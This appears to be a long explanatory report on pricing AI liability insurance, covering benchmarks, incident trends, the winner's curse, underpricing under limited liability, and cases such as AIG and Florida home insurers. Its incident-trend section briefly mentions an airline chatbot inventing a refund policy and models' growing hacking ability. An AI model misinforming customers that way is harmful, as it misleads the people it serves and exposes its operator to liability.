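Better tests should shrink the ambiguity loading, but insurers don't agree that today's tests can do so. *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, Pocock's June 2026 report for Gallagher Re, was the source of Gallagher's call for better methods. It mainly criticized benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. Rosanes reports that Gallagher Re considers benchmarks unfit for underwriting and says they weren't designed for it. They measure how well a model performs under controlled conditions, but an insurer needs to know how and how often it fails, and whether many clients' systems would fail together.

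Developers also increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks. This inflates the scores and may make models more alike, which would increase accumulation risk. Restricted access to models such as Mythos is another problem. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and published the results, but Gallagher Re says that insurers need wider independent access. Ed Pocock told Mixides (2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*) that without it, insurers could end up "loading for uncertainty rather than reflecting actual risk". The survey evidence suggests that he is right, and that some insurers would refuse to sell cover at all.

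Trout and colleagues propose testing the system a client actually uses, on the tasks it will perform, rather than pricing from benchmarks. They would repeat the tests regularly as models change. Gallagher Re recommends much the same, including realistic inputs, adversarial tests and continued monitoring. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone can yet turn the measurements into reliable prices, and less about what insurers should measure.

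The sceptics have the stronger case on whether test scores can be used to set premiums. An insurer needs evidence that systems with worse scores go on to cause more claims, and that the scores also help predict what those claims cost. Proeve hasn't seen a public demonstration of this, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. He adds that results from Armilla and AIUC aren't independent, because each firm sells insurance on the systems it evaluates. Munich Re says it has gone further than most. Michael von Gablenz, who leads its AI insurance team, said in Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* (2026) that adding questions to an application form isn't enough, and that his team has developed a dedicated pricing method.

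Most AI underwriting still relies on asking applicants questions, chiefly about how they approve and supervise their AI systems. Proeve says that when cyber insurers asked applicants whether they used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, half of those who ticked "yes" hadn't set it up properly. Insurers began to check only after a wave of ransomware claims.

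### Fewer incidents per use, larger worst cases

Any price based on past incidents also assumes something about how the risk will change. AIUC has tried to measure the trend with two indices, published by Trout and colleagues, that use public data from 2023 to 2025. The incident index averages four series: reports in a public database of AI incidents, lawsuits, and safety disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic. The usage index combines numbers of users, messages, the amount of text processed, and companies' spending on AI models, with spending given double weight. By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

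The index still falls when AIUC removes any single series, by between 69% and 89%. The size of the fall is less reliable. The index has only three yearly points, and some series have no figures for 2023. It also mixes harms that occurred with harms that companies prevented, and Trout and colleagues suspect that the public database misses a growing share of incidents. In their one comparison within a single company, the ratio of OpenAI's moderation actions to the messages its users sent fell by only 12.5% from 2024 to 2025. Better detection may have increased moderation, so this figure could understate the improvement.

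Even if the 80% figure is right, total incidents nearly quadrupled. An insurer that based its premiums on a client's headcount could therefore lose money even as the technology became safer per use. If a client's use grew 4.5-fold in a year, roughly the rate in the index, and its incidents doubled, a premium that ignored usage would cover only half the losses it was meant to cover.

The index also counts incidents without weighting them by cost, and the worst ones seem to be getting more expensive. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. Families have since brought wrongful death suits against AI companies, which Trout and colleagues think could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They also cite the hacking ability of models such as Mythos and experimental evidence that AI systems' abilities are improving faster than their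 reliability. These examples don't establish a trend, and lawsuits against rich companies would attract attention in any case. But if incidents per use fell by 80% while their average cost rose tenfold, the expected loss per use would double and the index would still show an 80% improvement.

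## Why competition can push prices below expected losses

Buyers may pay too little for AI coverage even when underwriters' loss estimates are right on average, because the lowest quote tends to come from the insurer that has underestimated the risk most. This effect, known as the winner's curse, can occur even when every underwriter is honest and careful, as long as their estimates differ.

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three employees of the oil company ARCO, coined the term "winner's curse" in 1971. Oil companies had been earning poor returns on drilling rights bought at auction in the Gulf of Mexico, apparently because each site went to whichever company had overestimated its oil the most. According to a report by British actuaries, the GIRO Working Party's *Winner's Curse* (2009), the three also auctioned jars of five-cent coins, which almost always sold for more than the coins were worth.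 In insurance, the lowest bid wins instead. The Actuaries Institute's *The Winner's Curse* says conditions are ideal for the curse when bidders struggle to value an item, it is worth about the same to all of them, and they learn its true value slowly. Liability cover for a new AI system can easily meet all these conditions.

### One policy, several estimates

Suppose a policy has a true expected loss of $1 million. Each insurer's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, so no insurer is biased. Each adds a 25% loading to its estimate, and the buyer takes the lowest quote.

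The chance that all *n* estimates are more than *t* million dollars above the $0.5 million minimum is (1 − *t*)^*n*. Integrating this over *t* from 0 to 1 gives 1/(*n* + 1), so the lowest estimate averages 0.5 + 1/(*n* + 1) million dollars.

| Insurers quoting | Average lowest estimate | Average winning premium | Chance the premium is below the expected loss | Loading needed to cover claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
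| 1 | $1.00 million | $1.25 million | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | $0.83 million | $1.04 million | 51% | 20% |
| 5 | $0.67 million | $0.83 million | 83% | 50% |
| 10 | $0.59 million | $0.74 million | 97% | 69% |

With five insurers, the winner collects an average of $0.83 million to pay claims that average $1 million. All five would have to raise their loadings to 50% to cover the claims, and that would still leave nothing for expenses or capital.

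The example assumes that the policy would cost every insurer the same, that their errors are independent, and that the buyer cares only about price. Each insurer also quotes once, without seeing the other quotes, and keeps the same loading however many rivals it has. Real buyers are a little less driven by price. In a small survey of brokers by the GIRO Working Party, 64% said they typically collected fewer than five quotes. But the brokers ranked price as the most important factor in choosing an insurer, and 55% said the highest quote was typically 50% to 100% above the lowest. In the example with five insurers, the highest estimate averages twice the lowest, which is at the top of that range.

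Insurers' errors are rarely independent, because they read the same reports and hire from the same firms. The GIRO Working Party derives a formula that allows for this. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the curse reduces the winner's expected profit by

*β* × *σ* × √(1 − *ρ*) × *ξ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the estimates, *ρ* is the correlation between them, and *β* is how much the premium rises for each extra dollar of estimated loss. The last term, *ξ*, depends on the number of insurers. It is zero for one, 0.56 for two and 1.16 for five. A correlation of 0.75 halves the curse. Insurers that all priced AI agents from the same set of tests would therefore suffer less from it, but any fault in the tests would mislead all of them at once.

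The winner's curse can be severe when underwriters test a system separately. Under the pricing formula applied earlier to a customer-service agent, three harmful errors in 10,000 test conversations led to a premium of $150,000, or $50,000 per error. Suppose three is the agent's true average, and five underwriters each run their own 10,000 conversations. The lowest of their five error counts will average about 1.2, which leads to a quote of about $59,000. The expected loss, after the adjustments for sector and accumulation, is $90,000. If each underwriter ran 100,000 conversations, the lowest quote would average roughly $120,000, which is above the expected loss provided that the underwriters' other assumptions were right.

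### Adding a margin for winning

An experienced bidder prices a contract assuming its quote will be the lowest. Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, explain why an insurer can underprice even with an unbiased forecast. If it wins, its rivals probably estimated higher losses, which is evidence that its own estimate was too low. It should therefore add a margin to its quote in advance, and a larger one when it has more rivals or estimates vary more.

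An insurer that raises its prices alone loses customers. The GIRO Working Party simulated insurers that all aim for a 70% loss ratio and whose quotes vary by about 10%. The average loss ratio rises to 78.1% when four of them compete and to 82.8% when ten do. If one of the four raises its prices by 10%, its market share falls from 25% to 8%. Its loss ratio falls only to 75.3%, rather than the 71% it would reach if it kept the same customers, because the contracts it still wins are mostly those whose losses it has badly underestimated.

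Insurers in an old line of business may correct for the winner's curse without knowing about it. If their claims keep exceeding their target, they raise their basic rates until they meet it. This correction takes years of claims and works only while the number of competitors stays about the same. Insurers selling AI cover have had neither a stable market nor a long claims record.

Better pricing doesn't necessarily help an insurer grow, either. In the simulations, an insurer whose errors were half as large as its rivals' had a better loss ratio but lost market share, because a rival usually quoted less by mistake. An insurer with errors twice as large gained market share and had the worst loss ratio. Accuracy was still useful, because with six less accurate rivals, the more accurate insurer could cut its prices by 4%, win back its share and keep a lower loss ratio than theirs. But even if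 Kvist is right that only insurers with roughly accurate prices survive, the insurer growing fastest in the first years of a market may be the one with the worst estimates.

Mumpower (1991), in *Risk, Ambiguity, Insurance, and the Winner's Curse*, argued that insurers' aversion to ambiguity can provide some of the missing margin. Where experts disagree about a probability, insurers' estimates are likely to be more spread out, so the lowest will be further below the true probability. An insurer that charges extra for ambiguity adds the most where it most needs protection. An ambiguity loading that looks irrational for a single insurer may therefore be sensible for one facing competitors.

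Experiments give this argument some support. Bazerman and Samuelson, in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, found that uncertainty about an item's value affects how often the winner's curse occurs and how large it is. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compares auctions in which bidders are unsure of an item's value with equivalent ones in which they are unsure of a probability, which is closer to an underwriter's problem. People bid too much when the value was uncertain, but when the probability was uncertain they bid less than they should in theory, and the winners suffered less from the curse. The bidders were laboratory subjects rather than underwriters, so the result shows only that such caution is possible.

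Whether this caution is large enough depends on the number of bidders. Cabantous and colleagues found that insurers add 25% to 30% for ambiguity. In the $1 million example, that would offset the winner's curse for two insurers but not for three, which would need to add 33%. The larger loadings in the 1993 surveys might be enough for five. However, those surveys report average prices, and buyers tend to choose the lowest. Thaler (1988) makes this point in *The Winner's Curse* with the jar of coins, where the average bid is below the jar's value but the winning bid is above it. Similarly, most insurers could overprice an AI risk while the policy that sells is still too cheap.

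### Low prices on purpose

Insurers also sometimes knowingly charge less than a policy costs them. One ordinary reason is that finding and vetting a new client is expensive. Suppose an insurer expects a policy to cost $100,000 a year in claims and administration, plus a one-time $30,000 to win the client. If it expects the client to stay for five years, it could charge $90,000 in the first year and $110,000 in each of the next four. Ignoring interest, it would break even, although its first premium was $10,000 below the expected yearly cost. Anyone who took that premium as the insurer's view of the risk would think the client safer than the insurer does.

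Rivals then have a reason to cut their prices too. Harrington and Danzon point out that an established insurer has already paid to attract its clients and earns that money back when they renew. If a newcomer undercuts it, the insurer may do better to cut its price and keep the client, as long as the new price covers the cost of serving that client for another year. A few insurers with low prices can therefore lead others to lower theirs, even if those others have estimated the risk correctly.

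In the GIRO simulations, defending market share can be costly. Two insurers start with half the market each and loss ratios of 74.2%, and then two more enter. To keep its 50% share, one of the original insurers has to cut its prices by 8.6%, which raises its loss ratio to 81.4%. The other three end up with a loss ratio of 80%. Without the cut, all four would have had a loss ratio of 78.1%.

Claims data also attract insurers to a new line of insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a "wait and see" strategy, in which an insurer offers small or limited policies without much modelling, watches the claims come in, and adjusts. In a competitive market, it may also underprice those policies to collect more claims data than its rivals, hoping that better data will later let it choose clients and set prices more accurately. The limits are small, so an insurer can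 treat the losses as a research expense.

Selling coverage at a loss to gather claims data seems to make less sense for AI agents than it did for earlier technologies, because data on AI go out of date so quickly. An insurer may still accept losses to win customers. Gathering data this way also has little appeal for catastrophic risks, because the insurer would have to wait for a ruinous claim to get the data. Trout finds that insurers facing new catastrophic risks typically leave the market instead.

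### Soft and hard markets

Liability insurance has swung between what insurers call soft markets, when cover is cheap and plentiful, and hard markets, when it is expensive and scarce. In a soft market, insurers compete for business while the claims on their recent policies are still unknown. When those claims turn out higher than expected, insurers lose capital and then raise prices, narrow their terms or stop selling.

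Insurers can't always replace lost capital quickly. Cummins and Danzon, in *Price Financial Quality and Capital Flows*, assume that money from outside investors costs an insurer more than money it has kept, partly because outsiders know less about its finances. With less capital, insurers can't safely sell as many policies, so the price of cover may rise even for clients whose risk hasn't changed.

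The winner's curse can add to these swings. In the GIRO simulations, the loss ratio rises whenever a competitor enters, even though no insurer has changed its method or its target. An underwriter who monitored only the firm's own quotes would see no fall in prices. When losses drive competitors out, the loss ratio falls.

Sometimes one insurer holds down prices across the market. HIH, an Australian company, cut its prices for public liability cover in the 1990s to gain market share, and continued late in the decade, when rivals were leaving the market or charging more. The GIRO Working Party reports that HIH needed cash from new premiums to meet its mounting losses. While HIH was trading, the market price reflected that need for cash more than any insurer's assessment of the risk. After it collapsed, the remaining insurers charged realistic prices, which was hard on clients who had grown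 used to HIH's.

### The US liability crisis of the 1980s

Harrington and Danzon examined a larger case, the US general liability insurance crisis of the mid-1980s. This insurance had been cheap in the early 1980s, but then prices rose sharply and some businesses struggled to buy it at all. Many people in the industry believed that insurers had caused the crisis by recklessly cutting prices to protect their market share.

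Low premiums alone don't prove that competition pushed prices below expected losses. Liability insurers invest premiums for years before paying claims, and interest rates were high. At 10% interest, an insurer needs only about $621,000 today to pay a $1 million claim in five years, so it can charge less than the expected claim and still make money. Harrington and Danzon therefore discounted future claims to their value at the time. Even after discounting, the updated figures show that premiums for 1983 and 1984 failed to cover claims and operating expenses. But insurers could have priced those policies sensibly and then faced unexpectedly high claims.

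To look for avoidable underpricing, Harrington and Danzon tested two hypotheses:

- **Moral hazard.** Some insurers charged too little because they had little to lose from failure. Limited liability protected their owners, and state guaranty funds, which pay some of the claims on failed insurers, made customers less wary of weak companies.
- **Heterogeneous information.** Some insurers, especially inexperienced ones, had optimistic forecasts and fell victim to the winner's curse.

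The study covered more than 200 insurers in each year from 1980 to 1982. Comparable prices weren't available, so the researchers used two indirect measures. One was how much each insurer revised its estimate of a year's claims over the following five years. The other was how fast its premiums grew, after subtracting what it passed to reinsurers. An insurer that had charged too little should have had both large upward revisions and fast growth, while one that was merely unlucky would have had only the revisions.

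The evidence favoured moral hazard. Insurers that passed more of their liabilities to reinsurers generally had larger revisions and grew faster, which suggests that some used reinsurance to hide low prices and rapid expansion from regulators. Mutuals, which have no outside shareholders to gain from a gamble, had revisions that were 14 to 37 percentage points smaller in all three years. They also grew more slowly, though the difference was statistically significant in only two of those years.

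New entrants grew faster in some years, but their revisions were no larger than other insurers', so inexperience doesn't seem to have made them underprice. Across the whole sample, insurers with larger revisions tended to grow faster. Either hypothesis would predict that, and excluding a few extreme cases weakened the link for 1980 and 1981.

This weakens the view that insurance is cheap mainly because of honest error, but it doesn't rule it out, because inexperience is only a rough measure of bad information. Established insurers can also be too optimistic, and if they matched the newcomers' price cuts, the differences the study was looking for would have shrunk. In later work on a similar question, *Crises in Medical Malpractice Insurance*, Harrington and colleagues cite evidence of excessive price-cutting in the early 1980s and the mid-to-late 1990s, and treat the winner's curse and excessive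 risk-taking as possible causes.

Much of the shortfall had neither cause. The average upward revision grew from 19% for 1980 to 39% for 1982, which Harrington and Danzon take as a sign that claims surprised the whole industry. Reinsurers had especially large revisions but grew no faster than other insurers, which is consistent with mistaken forecasts rather than reckless pricing. Averaging every insurer's forecast in 1982 would have eliminated the winner's curse, but the result would probably still have been too low.

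### Where AI cover is likely to be too cheap

Trout applies the argument about competition to a law that doesn't yet exist. The law would require many AI developers and users to carry liability insurance with fairly low limits, perhaps $100 million, and would let insurers exclude catastrophes. Trout expects several large specialist insurers to compete for this business. Uncertainty would push premiums up, while insurers' desire for market share and claims data would push them down, and Trout doesn't say which effect would be stronger.

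If the law also accepted insurers with weak finances, Trout thinks a race to the bottom could lead to further underpricing. Trout plays down this extra effect in a footnote, because insurers with poor financial ratings might avoid such a novel market while they try to improve their ratings. Trout's employer, AIUC, would have to compete with any cheap sellers, which could bias the forecast, but the forecast follows from ordinary economics and Trout doesn't claim the effect would be large.

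For larger risks, Trout predicts the opposite problem. Drawing on conversations with insurers, Trout expects cover for catastrophes at frontier developers to cost about 6% to 10% of the policy limit, for limits up to a few hundred million dollars, and expects that probably no insurer would sell cover above roughly $500 million. Typical cyber premiums are between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit. The gap doesn't prove that insurers would overcharge, since the risk may well be that much greater, but insurers competing for market share would not set prices this high.

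Since then, insurers appear to have been withdrawing from AI risk more than competing on price. *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (Buckley, 2026), a summary of a panel discussion, dates major insurers' interest in AI exclusions to late 2025. The exclusions that followed in 2026 also suggest withdrawal, since insurers competing hard for AI business would be unlikely to exclude it from their policies.

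But the winner's curse can persist when insurers withdraw. Suppose that in the $1 million example the three insurers with the highest estimates refuse to quote. The winning premium still averages $0.83 million, because the insurer with the lowest estimate would have won anyway. The strength of the curse depends on how many insurers considered the risk, including those that turned it down. The curse weakens if insurers leave for reasons unrelated to their estimates, such as a general policy against accumulation risk. The remaining insurers can also charge more if they know the buyer has few alternatives. A frontier developer looking for a very high limit is probably in that position, but a small firm insuring a chatbot may not be.

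Underpricing seems most likely where AI losses are a small part of a policy that many insurers want to sell, and cyber insurance is the obvious candidate. Trout reports that cyber premiums rose steeply after heavy losses in 2020 and 2021 and have since returned to their pre-pandemic level. Even the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, didn't raise premiums substantially. Loss ratios have been healthy, so cyber cover as a whole doesn't appear to be underpriced. But an insurer that added a charge for AI could lose the entire policy to a rival that didn't, so competition may keep the price of the AI portion close to zero.

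Competition can also reduce the scrutiny that accurate prices depend on. Lukasz Szpruch of the University of Edinburgh, who co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, told the panel that companies buying cyber cover often chose insurers that asked fewer questions about their security. If AI insurers compete in the same way, their estimates will be less accurate and more varied, which makes the winner's curse worse. Armilla and AIUC plan to base their underwriting on test results, which also requires customers to accept testing even when a competitor offers cover without it.

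Insurers' sales and loss figures could show whether AI cover is priced too low, at least for common losses. Trout and colleagues recommend that regulators encourage or require insurers to report how many AI policies they have sold, the premiums they collected and their loss ratios. These figures would be most useful if they separated new policies from renewals, because a low first-year premium could reflect either a discount or a low estimate of the risk.

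## Why an insurer can gain by understating rare, very large losses

An insurer that suffers the winner's curse loses money, so every insurer has a reason to guard against it. That reason can disappear when losses are rare and very large. The owners of an insurance company have limited liability, which means they can lose only what they invested. If a loss is much larger than the company's assets, other people pay most of it, and the owners can profit from a premium that is far too low.

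### How a premium that is too low can pay

Suppose an insurer with $100 million of capital covers 1,000 firms that all rely on the same AI model. Each policy has a $1 million limit. The only risk is a 2% chance each year that a fault in the model produces a full claim from every firm, for a total of $1 billion. The expected loss is $20 million a year, but the insurer charges each firm $10,000 and collects only $10 million.

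The owners keep the $10 million in a year without a very large loss. If one occurs, the insurer pays out its capital and that year's premiums, $110 million in total, and fails with $890 million of claims unpaid.

| | Clean year (98%) | Bad year (2%) | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | +$10 million | −$100 million | +$7.8 million |
| People with unpaid claims | $0 | −$890 million | −$17.8 million |
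| Total | +$10 million | −$990 million | −$10 million |

The owners expect to gain 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = $7.8 million a year, plus the investment returns on their capital. The two groups together expect to lose $10 million, because the premium is that much less than the expected loss.

With a premium *P*, capital *K* and a yearly probability *p* of the loss, the owners' expected profit is (1 − *p*)*P* − *pK*. As long as the loss exceeds the capital and the premium combined, its size doesn't affect their expected profit, so they have no reason to estimate it. They break even at a premium of *pK*/(1 − *p*), which is about $2 million here, or a tenth of the expected loss. A rival with enough capital to pay every claim would have to charge at least $20 million before adding any loading, so it would lose the business.

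The claims record is unlikely to show soon that the price is too low. The chance of five years in a row without a claim is 0.98⁵, or 90%, and the chance of ten is 82%. After ten such years the owners have collected $100 million, as much as they put in, and the insurer can report a loss ratio of zero. An insurer that believed the yearly chance of a loss was 1% might charge the same $10 million, so an outsider couldn't tell from the price or the claims whether an insurer was mistaken or gambling.

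Buyers who understood this would refuse to pay $10 million, because a 2% chance of receiving $110 million between them is worth only $2.2 million a year. The owners' gain therefore depends on buyers who don't know how weak the insurer is, or don't much care. Many buyers of liability insurance might not care. The people an AI system harms don't choose the insurer, and a small vendor that buys a policy because its corporate customers insist on one may value the certificate more than the payout. The vendor's owners also have limited liability. Trout calls a firm judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to cover its potential liabilities, and such a firm has little to gain from an insurer that could pay in full.

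### The value of future business

An insurer that fails also loses its future profits. If these are worth *V* to the owners, their expected gain in millions of dollars becomes 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × (100 + *V*), which is zero when *V* is $390 million. Above that figure, the owners do better by pricing honestly. Extra capital has the same effect, so honest pricing is better for them once they stand to lose more than $490 million in capital and future profits combined.

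If investors want a 10% return, $390 million corresponds to profits of $39 million a year forever, or 39% of this insurer's capital every year. At the same 10%, the right to keep selling the underpriced cover until the fault occurs would contribute only about $65 million. A new insurer that specialises in AI probably wouldn't have future profits worth $390 million. A large company with profitable car, home and commercial business easily would, and it would also have more capital to lose.

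The deterrent weakens when an insurer is close to failure, because it has few future profits left to protect. HIH, the Australian insurer that kept liability prices low while it needed cash, was in roughly that position by the end of the 1990s. Large groups can also place a risky line of business in a separate subsidiary. If the subsidiary fails, the parent may lose only the capital it put there and some of its reputation.

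Future profits also deter only people who recognise the risk and share in what the company would lose. Managers on yearly bonuses may not.

### Who pays the rest

In the United States, some of the $890 million would fall on guaranty funds, the state schemes that pay part of a failed insurer's claims. A fund typically pays up to about $300,000 per claimant, using the failed insurer's remaining assets and a levy on the surviving insurers in the state (Abramson, Sastry and colleagues, 2025, *Insurance Guaranty Funds*).

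If each of the 1,000 firms in the example has one claimant owed $1 million, the fund pays out $300 million. If the failed insurer's $110 million is then divided between the fund and the claimants in proportion to what each is still owed, every claimant ends up with $377,000. The claimants lose $623 million in total, and the surviving insurers pay a net $267 million, some of which they will try to recover from their own customers. These figures are optimistic. Abramson and colleagues cite a finding that liquidators handed over only 33 cents for each dollar of assets a company had before it failed, and liquidations commonly last a decade or more.

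Nearly every state collects the levy only after an insurer fails. The amount depends on each surviving insurer's market share, not on how risky its business is, so a reckless insurer pays no more for this protection than a careful one of the same size. Banks, by contrast, pay for deposit insurance in advance, and riskier banks pay more.

Two older studies suggest that this arrangement encourages insurers to take risks. In *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*, Bohn and Hall note that an insurer can raise cash by selling policies, much as a bank does by taking deposits. Because a guaranty fund stands behind the policies, customers have less reason to check the insurer's finances. More than a third of the failed insurers they studied had increased their premiums by over 50% in the two years before failure. Growth was faster in lines where claims take years to arrive, which include most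 liability insurance. Honest insurers that underestimated their claims, and so won too much business, could show the same pattern. But Bohn and Hall also found less of this growth where regulators had more resources, which is easier to explain if some insurers were exploiting the funds.

*Guaranty Funds and Risktaking*, by Mayers, Lee and Smith, compares insurers' investments before and after states passed guaranty fund laws. Investments became riskier afterwards, but the increase was statistically significant only for insurers with shareholders. Harrington and Danzon's results for mutuals in the early 1980s are consistent with this.

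Guaranty funds can also discourage insurers that price carefully from selling coverage. Abramson and colleagues found that when an insurer got into difficulty, healthy competitors sold less home insurance in the states where that insurer operated than in other states, which reduced or postponed their levies. The effect also appeared after failures unrelated to the weather, such as those caused by accounting errors. It was negligible in New York, where insurers' payments don't depend on who has failed.

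Many claimants have no guaranty fund behind them, because the funds exclude "surplus lines" insurers, which states allow to cover unusual risks without a full licence. These insurers are well suited to offering new kinds of cover. Lloyd's of London sells most of its American business this way, although it has its own central fund. *The Regulatory Paradox of Climate Insurance* (2026) describes home insurers also shifting towards surplus lines and reorganising as smaller companies with little spare capital.

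The government may pay for the damage if it is large enough. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew cover in response, as they did with terrorism insurance after 2001. A government facing that prospect would be under pressure to pay. Anyone who expects the government to pay has less reason to care whether an insurer could, an effect Trout calls charity hazard.

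### AIG's credit default swaps

The best-known underpriced guarantees of recent decades were the credit default swaps sold by the Financial Products unit of American International Group (AIG). The seller of a credit default swap collects a regular fee and, in return, reimburses an investor for losses on a debt. Many of AIG's swaps covered the safest slices of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which banks assembled largely from mortgage-backed securities. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report on the 2008 crash, notes that an insurer selling an ordinary policy must set money aside for losses. The law didn't treat the swaps as insurance, and AIG's unit set nothing aside for a fall in the value of what it had guaranteed.

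AIG lost its top credit rating in the spring of 2005. Some of its executives were already worried about how much subprime mortgage debt (loans to borrowers with poor credit) lay behind the swaps. The unit still sold another $36 billion of them that year, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011). Between September 2005 and July 2006 it completed 37 deals, including one on a CDO in which 93% of the assets were subprime.

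AIG had provided no collateral when it signed the contracts, but it had promised to provide some if the guaranteed securities fell in value or its own credit rating dropped. In July 2007 Goldman Sachs demanded almost $2 billion of collateral. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve rescued AIG, and taxpayers received a stake of about 80%. The government eventually committed up to $182 billion to the rescue.

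There is good evidence that the people selling the swaps misjudged the risk. Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit, told the commission that an outside economist, Gary Gorton, used an actuarial model to check each deal, and that AIG's own credit officers had to approve it (Cassano 2010). Another executive testified that approval memos included spreadsheets listing every bond in a CDO and its rating (Forster 2010). Both witnesses had reputations to defend. But Cassano was still arguing in 2010 that AIG would have seen "few, if any, realised losses" if it had kept the swaps (Insurance Times, *Ex-AIG FP boss would have got taxpayer a better deal*). Even if he was right, AIG had promised cash when prices fell, and a model of eventual defaults did not measure the risk of having to provide it.

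AIG's incentives to sell swaps also mattered. Insurance Journal (2011) summarises the commission's conclusion that deregulation barred state insurance regulators from supervising the swaps, and that AIG had selected a weak federal regulator instead. A new swap brought in fees immediately and, with no reserve requirement, appeared to cost almost nothing. The unit's staff received a share of its new earnings as bonuses.

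The shareholders' limited liability explains less of AIG's behavior. At the start of 2005 AIG was the largest insurer in the world by market value, so *V* in the worked example was enormous, and its owners had far more to lose than they could earn in swap fees. Shareholders who understood the risk should have stopped the sales. AIG is better evidence that people will risk a valuable business when they trust a bad model or own little of the company than that owners gamble on purpose.

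### The bond insurers

MBIA and Ambac specialised in guaranteeing bonds and also covered the top slices of CDOs. The commission places both among the companies that suffered the greatest losses, and says that they, like AIG, had believed their own models. In those models, mortgage defaults in one region had little to do with defaults in another. If that had been true, pooling mortgages from different regions would have made the top slices very safe. But borrowers defaulted in many regions at once, and the guarantors found that they had a large accumulation risk in the part of the market they considered safest. Both companies lost their top ratings in 2008, and Ambac filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

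As insurance companies, MBIA and Ambac paid only when actual losses occurred, so they avoided the sudden demands for cash that overwhelmed AIG. But they made a similar pricing mistake despite being regulated, so a lack of regulation can't fully explain AIG's mistake, and regulating a seller as an insurer doesn't guarantee an accurate price.

Deliberate gambling by the owners seems to explain this case even less well than it explains AIG. A bond insurer lends its good credit rating to somebody else's debt and has almost nothing to sell without that rating, so the owners were risking their whole future business. Competition for fees may have encouraged optimism, but the main cause appears to have been error, which the rating agencies shared.

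### Florida's home insurers

Incentives seem to have mattered more in Florida. Sastry, Sen and Tenekedjieva (2024), in *When Insurers Exit*, followed the state's home insurers as established companies withdrew from areas exposed to hurricanes. Newer companies took their place, and most had their financial strength, meaning their ability to pay claims, rated by Demotech, a young agency. These newer insurers' market share grew from negligible in the 1990s to over 50% by 2018.

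| | Demotech-rated insurers | Insurers with only older agencies' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average assets | $300 million | Over $3 billion |
| States in which the average insurer operated | 3 | 27 |
| Share of premiums passed to reinsurers | Nearly 50% | Under 15% |
| Share that became insolvent, 2009 to 2022 | 19% | 0% |

The Demotech-rated companies' ratio of capital to the regulatory requirement was 57% lower on average. Nearly all of them were still rated A, which Demotech describes as "exceptional", or higher. Demotech estimates that companies with such ratings have a 2% to 10% chance of failing within ten years. The 19% failure rate covers a longer period, but at a steady rate, about 14% would still fail within ten years.

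The ratings mattered because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee a large share of American mortgages, accept a mortgage only if the home's insurer has a good enough rating. Both accept Demotech's ratings. Sastry and colleagues estimated how AM Best, a century-old rating agency, would have rated the same insurers. About 67% would have missed Freddie Mac's minimum and 21% would have missed Fannie Mae's. Their model explains only about 60% of the variation in AM Best's real ratings, so its estimates for individual companies could easily be wrong. Demotech argues that well-run regional insurers with proper reinsurance can be as stable as large ones.

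The Demotech-rated insurers charged about $38 a year less per $100,000 of cover, after adjusting for risk. A homeowner with a mortgage had little reason to pay more for a stronger company, because the lender would accept either. The lender could sell the mortgage to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, which charged no extra fee when the insurer was weak. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fragile insurers account for about 16% of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's expected losses in the state. As in the worked example, the insurer had little capital, a single event could strike most of its customers, buyers had little reason to care whether it was strong, and other people bore part of the losses.

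One of these insurers, Magnolia, began business in Florida in April 2008 with an A rating from Demotech. By the end of the year it had taken over more than 100,000 policies from the state-run insurer of last resort, which was trying to shrink. Magnolia had projected that claims would use 25% of its premiums and reinsurance 38%. Claims actually used 47% and reinsurance 55%, a total of 102% before any other expenses. Magnolia went into liquidation in April 2010.

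Magnolia's projections were badly wrong, but nobody can tell from the numbers whether its managers believed them. The study doesn't establish that insurers underpriced on purpose. Established companies were leaving anyway, and the state paid insurers bonuses of up to $100 for each policy they took over. The study does show that weak companies could sell cheap cover for years because the customers, lenders and agencies that might have objected had little reason to. Sastry says in an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Does Your Insurance Protect You From Climate Risk?* that prices are supposed to signal risk, and that with mispricing "the signal gets jammed".

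### What holds insurers back

Regulators respond to limited liability mainly by making owners put more at stake. American regulators compare an insurer's capital with a minimum calculated from the risks of its business. Below 200% of that minimum, the insurer must submit a plan to improve its finances. Below 150%, the regulator must examine the insurer and order corrections. Below 100%, the regulator may take control of the company, and below 70% it must.

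In *What Constrains Insolvency in Property Insurance?*, Wu (2025) used a model of home and property insurers with limited liability to estimate the effect of these rules. Removing the rules in the model lowered prices by 5.1%, raised the yearly insolvency rate by 0.09 percentage points, and led insurers to take more risks. Not all of the 5.1% is underpricing, because some of it would come from holding less capital, which is expensive. The small rise in insolvencies suggests that other restraints do much to prevent insolvency. Most insurers hold more capital than the rules require.

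Capital rules are weakest against the kind of loss in the worked example. A capital charge based on premiums falls when an insurer sets its premiums too low. Since 2017, American property insurers have also had to hold capital against a once-in-100-years catastrophe, but that requirement covers natural disasters, for which insurers have detailed models. If regulators applied the same test to AI and let insurers supply the probability, an insurer that used the true 2% would have to count the billion-dollar fault in full. An insurer that put the chance at 0.5%, below the test's 1% threshold, could leave it out. The same understatement would then lower both its price and its capital requirement.

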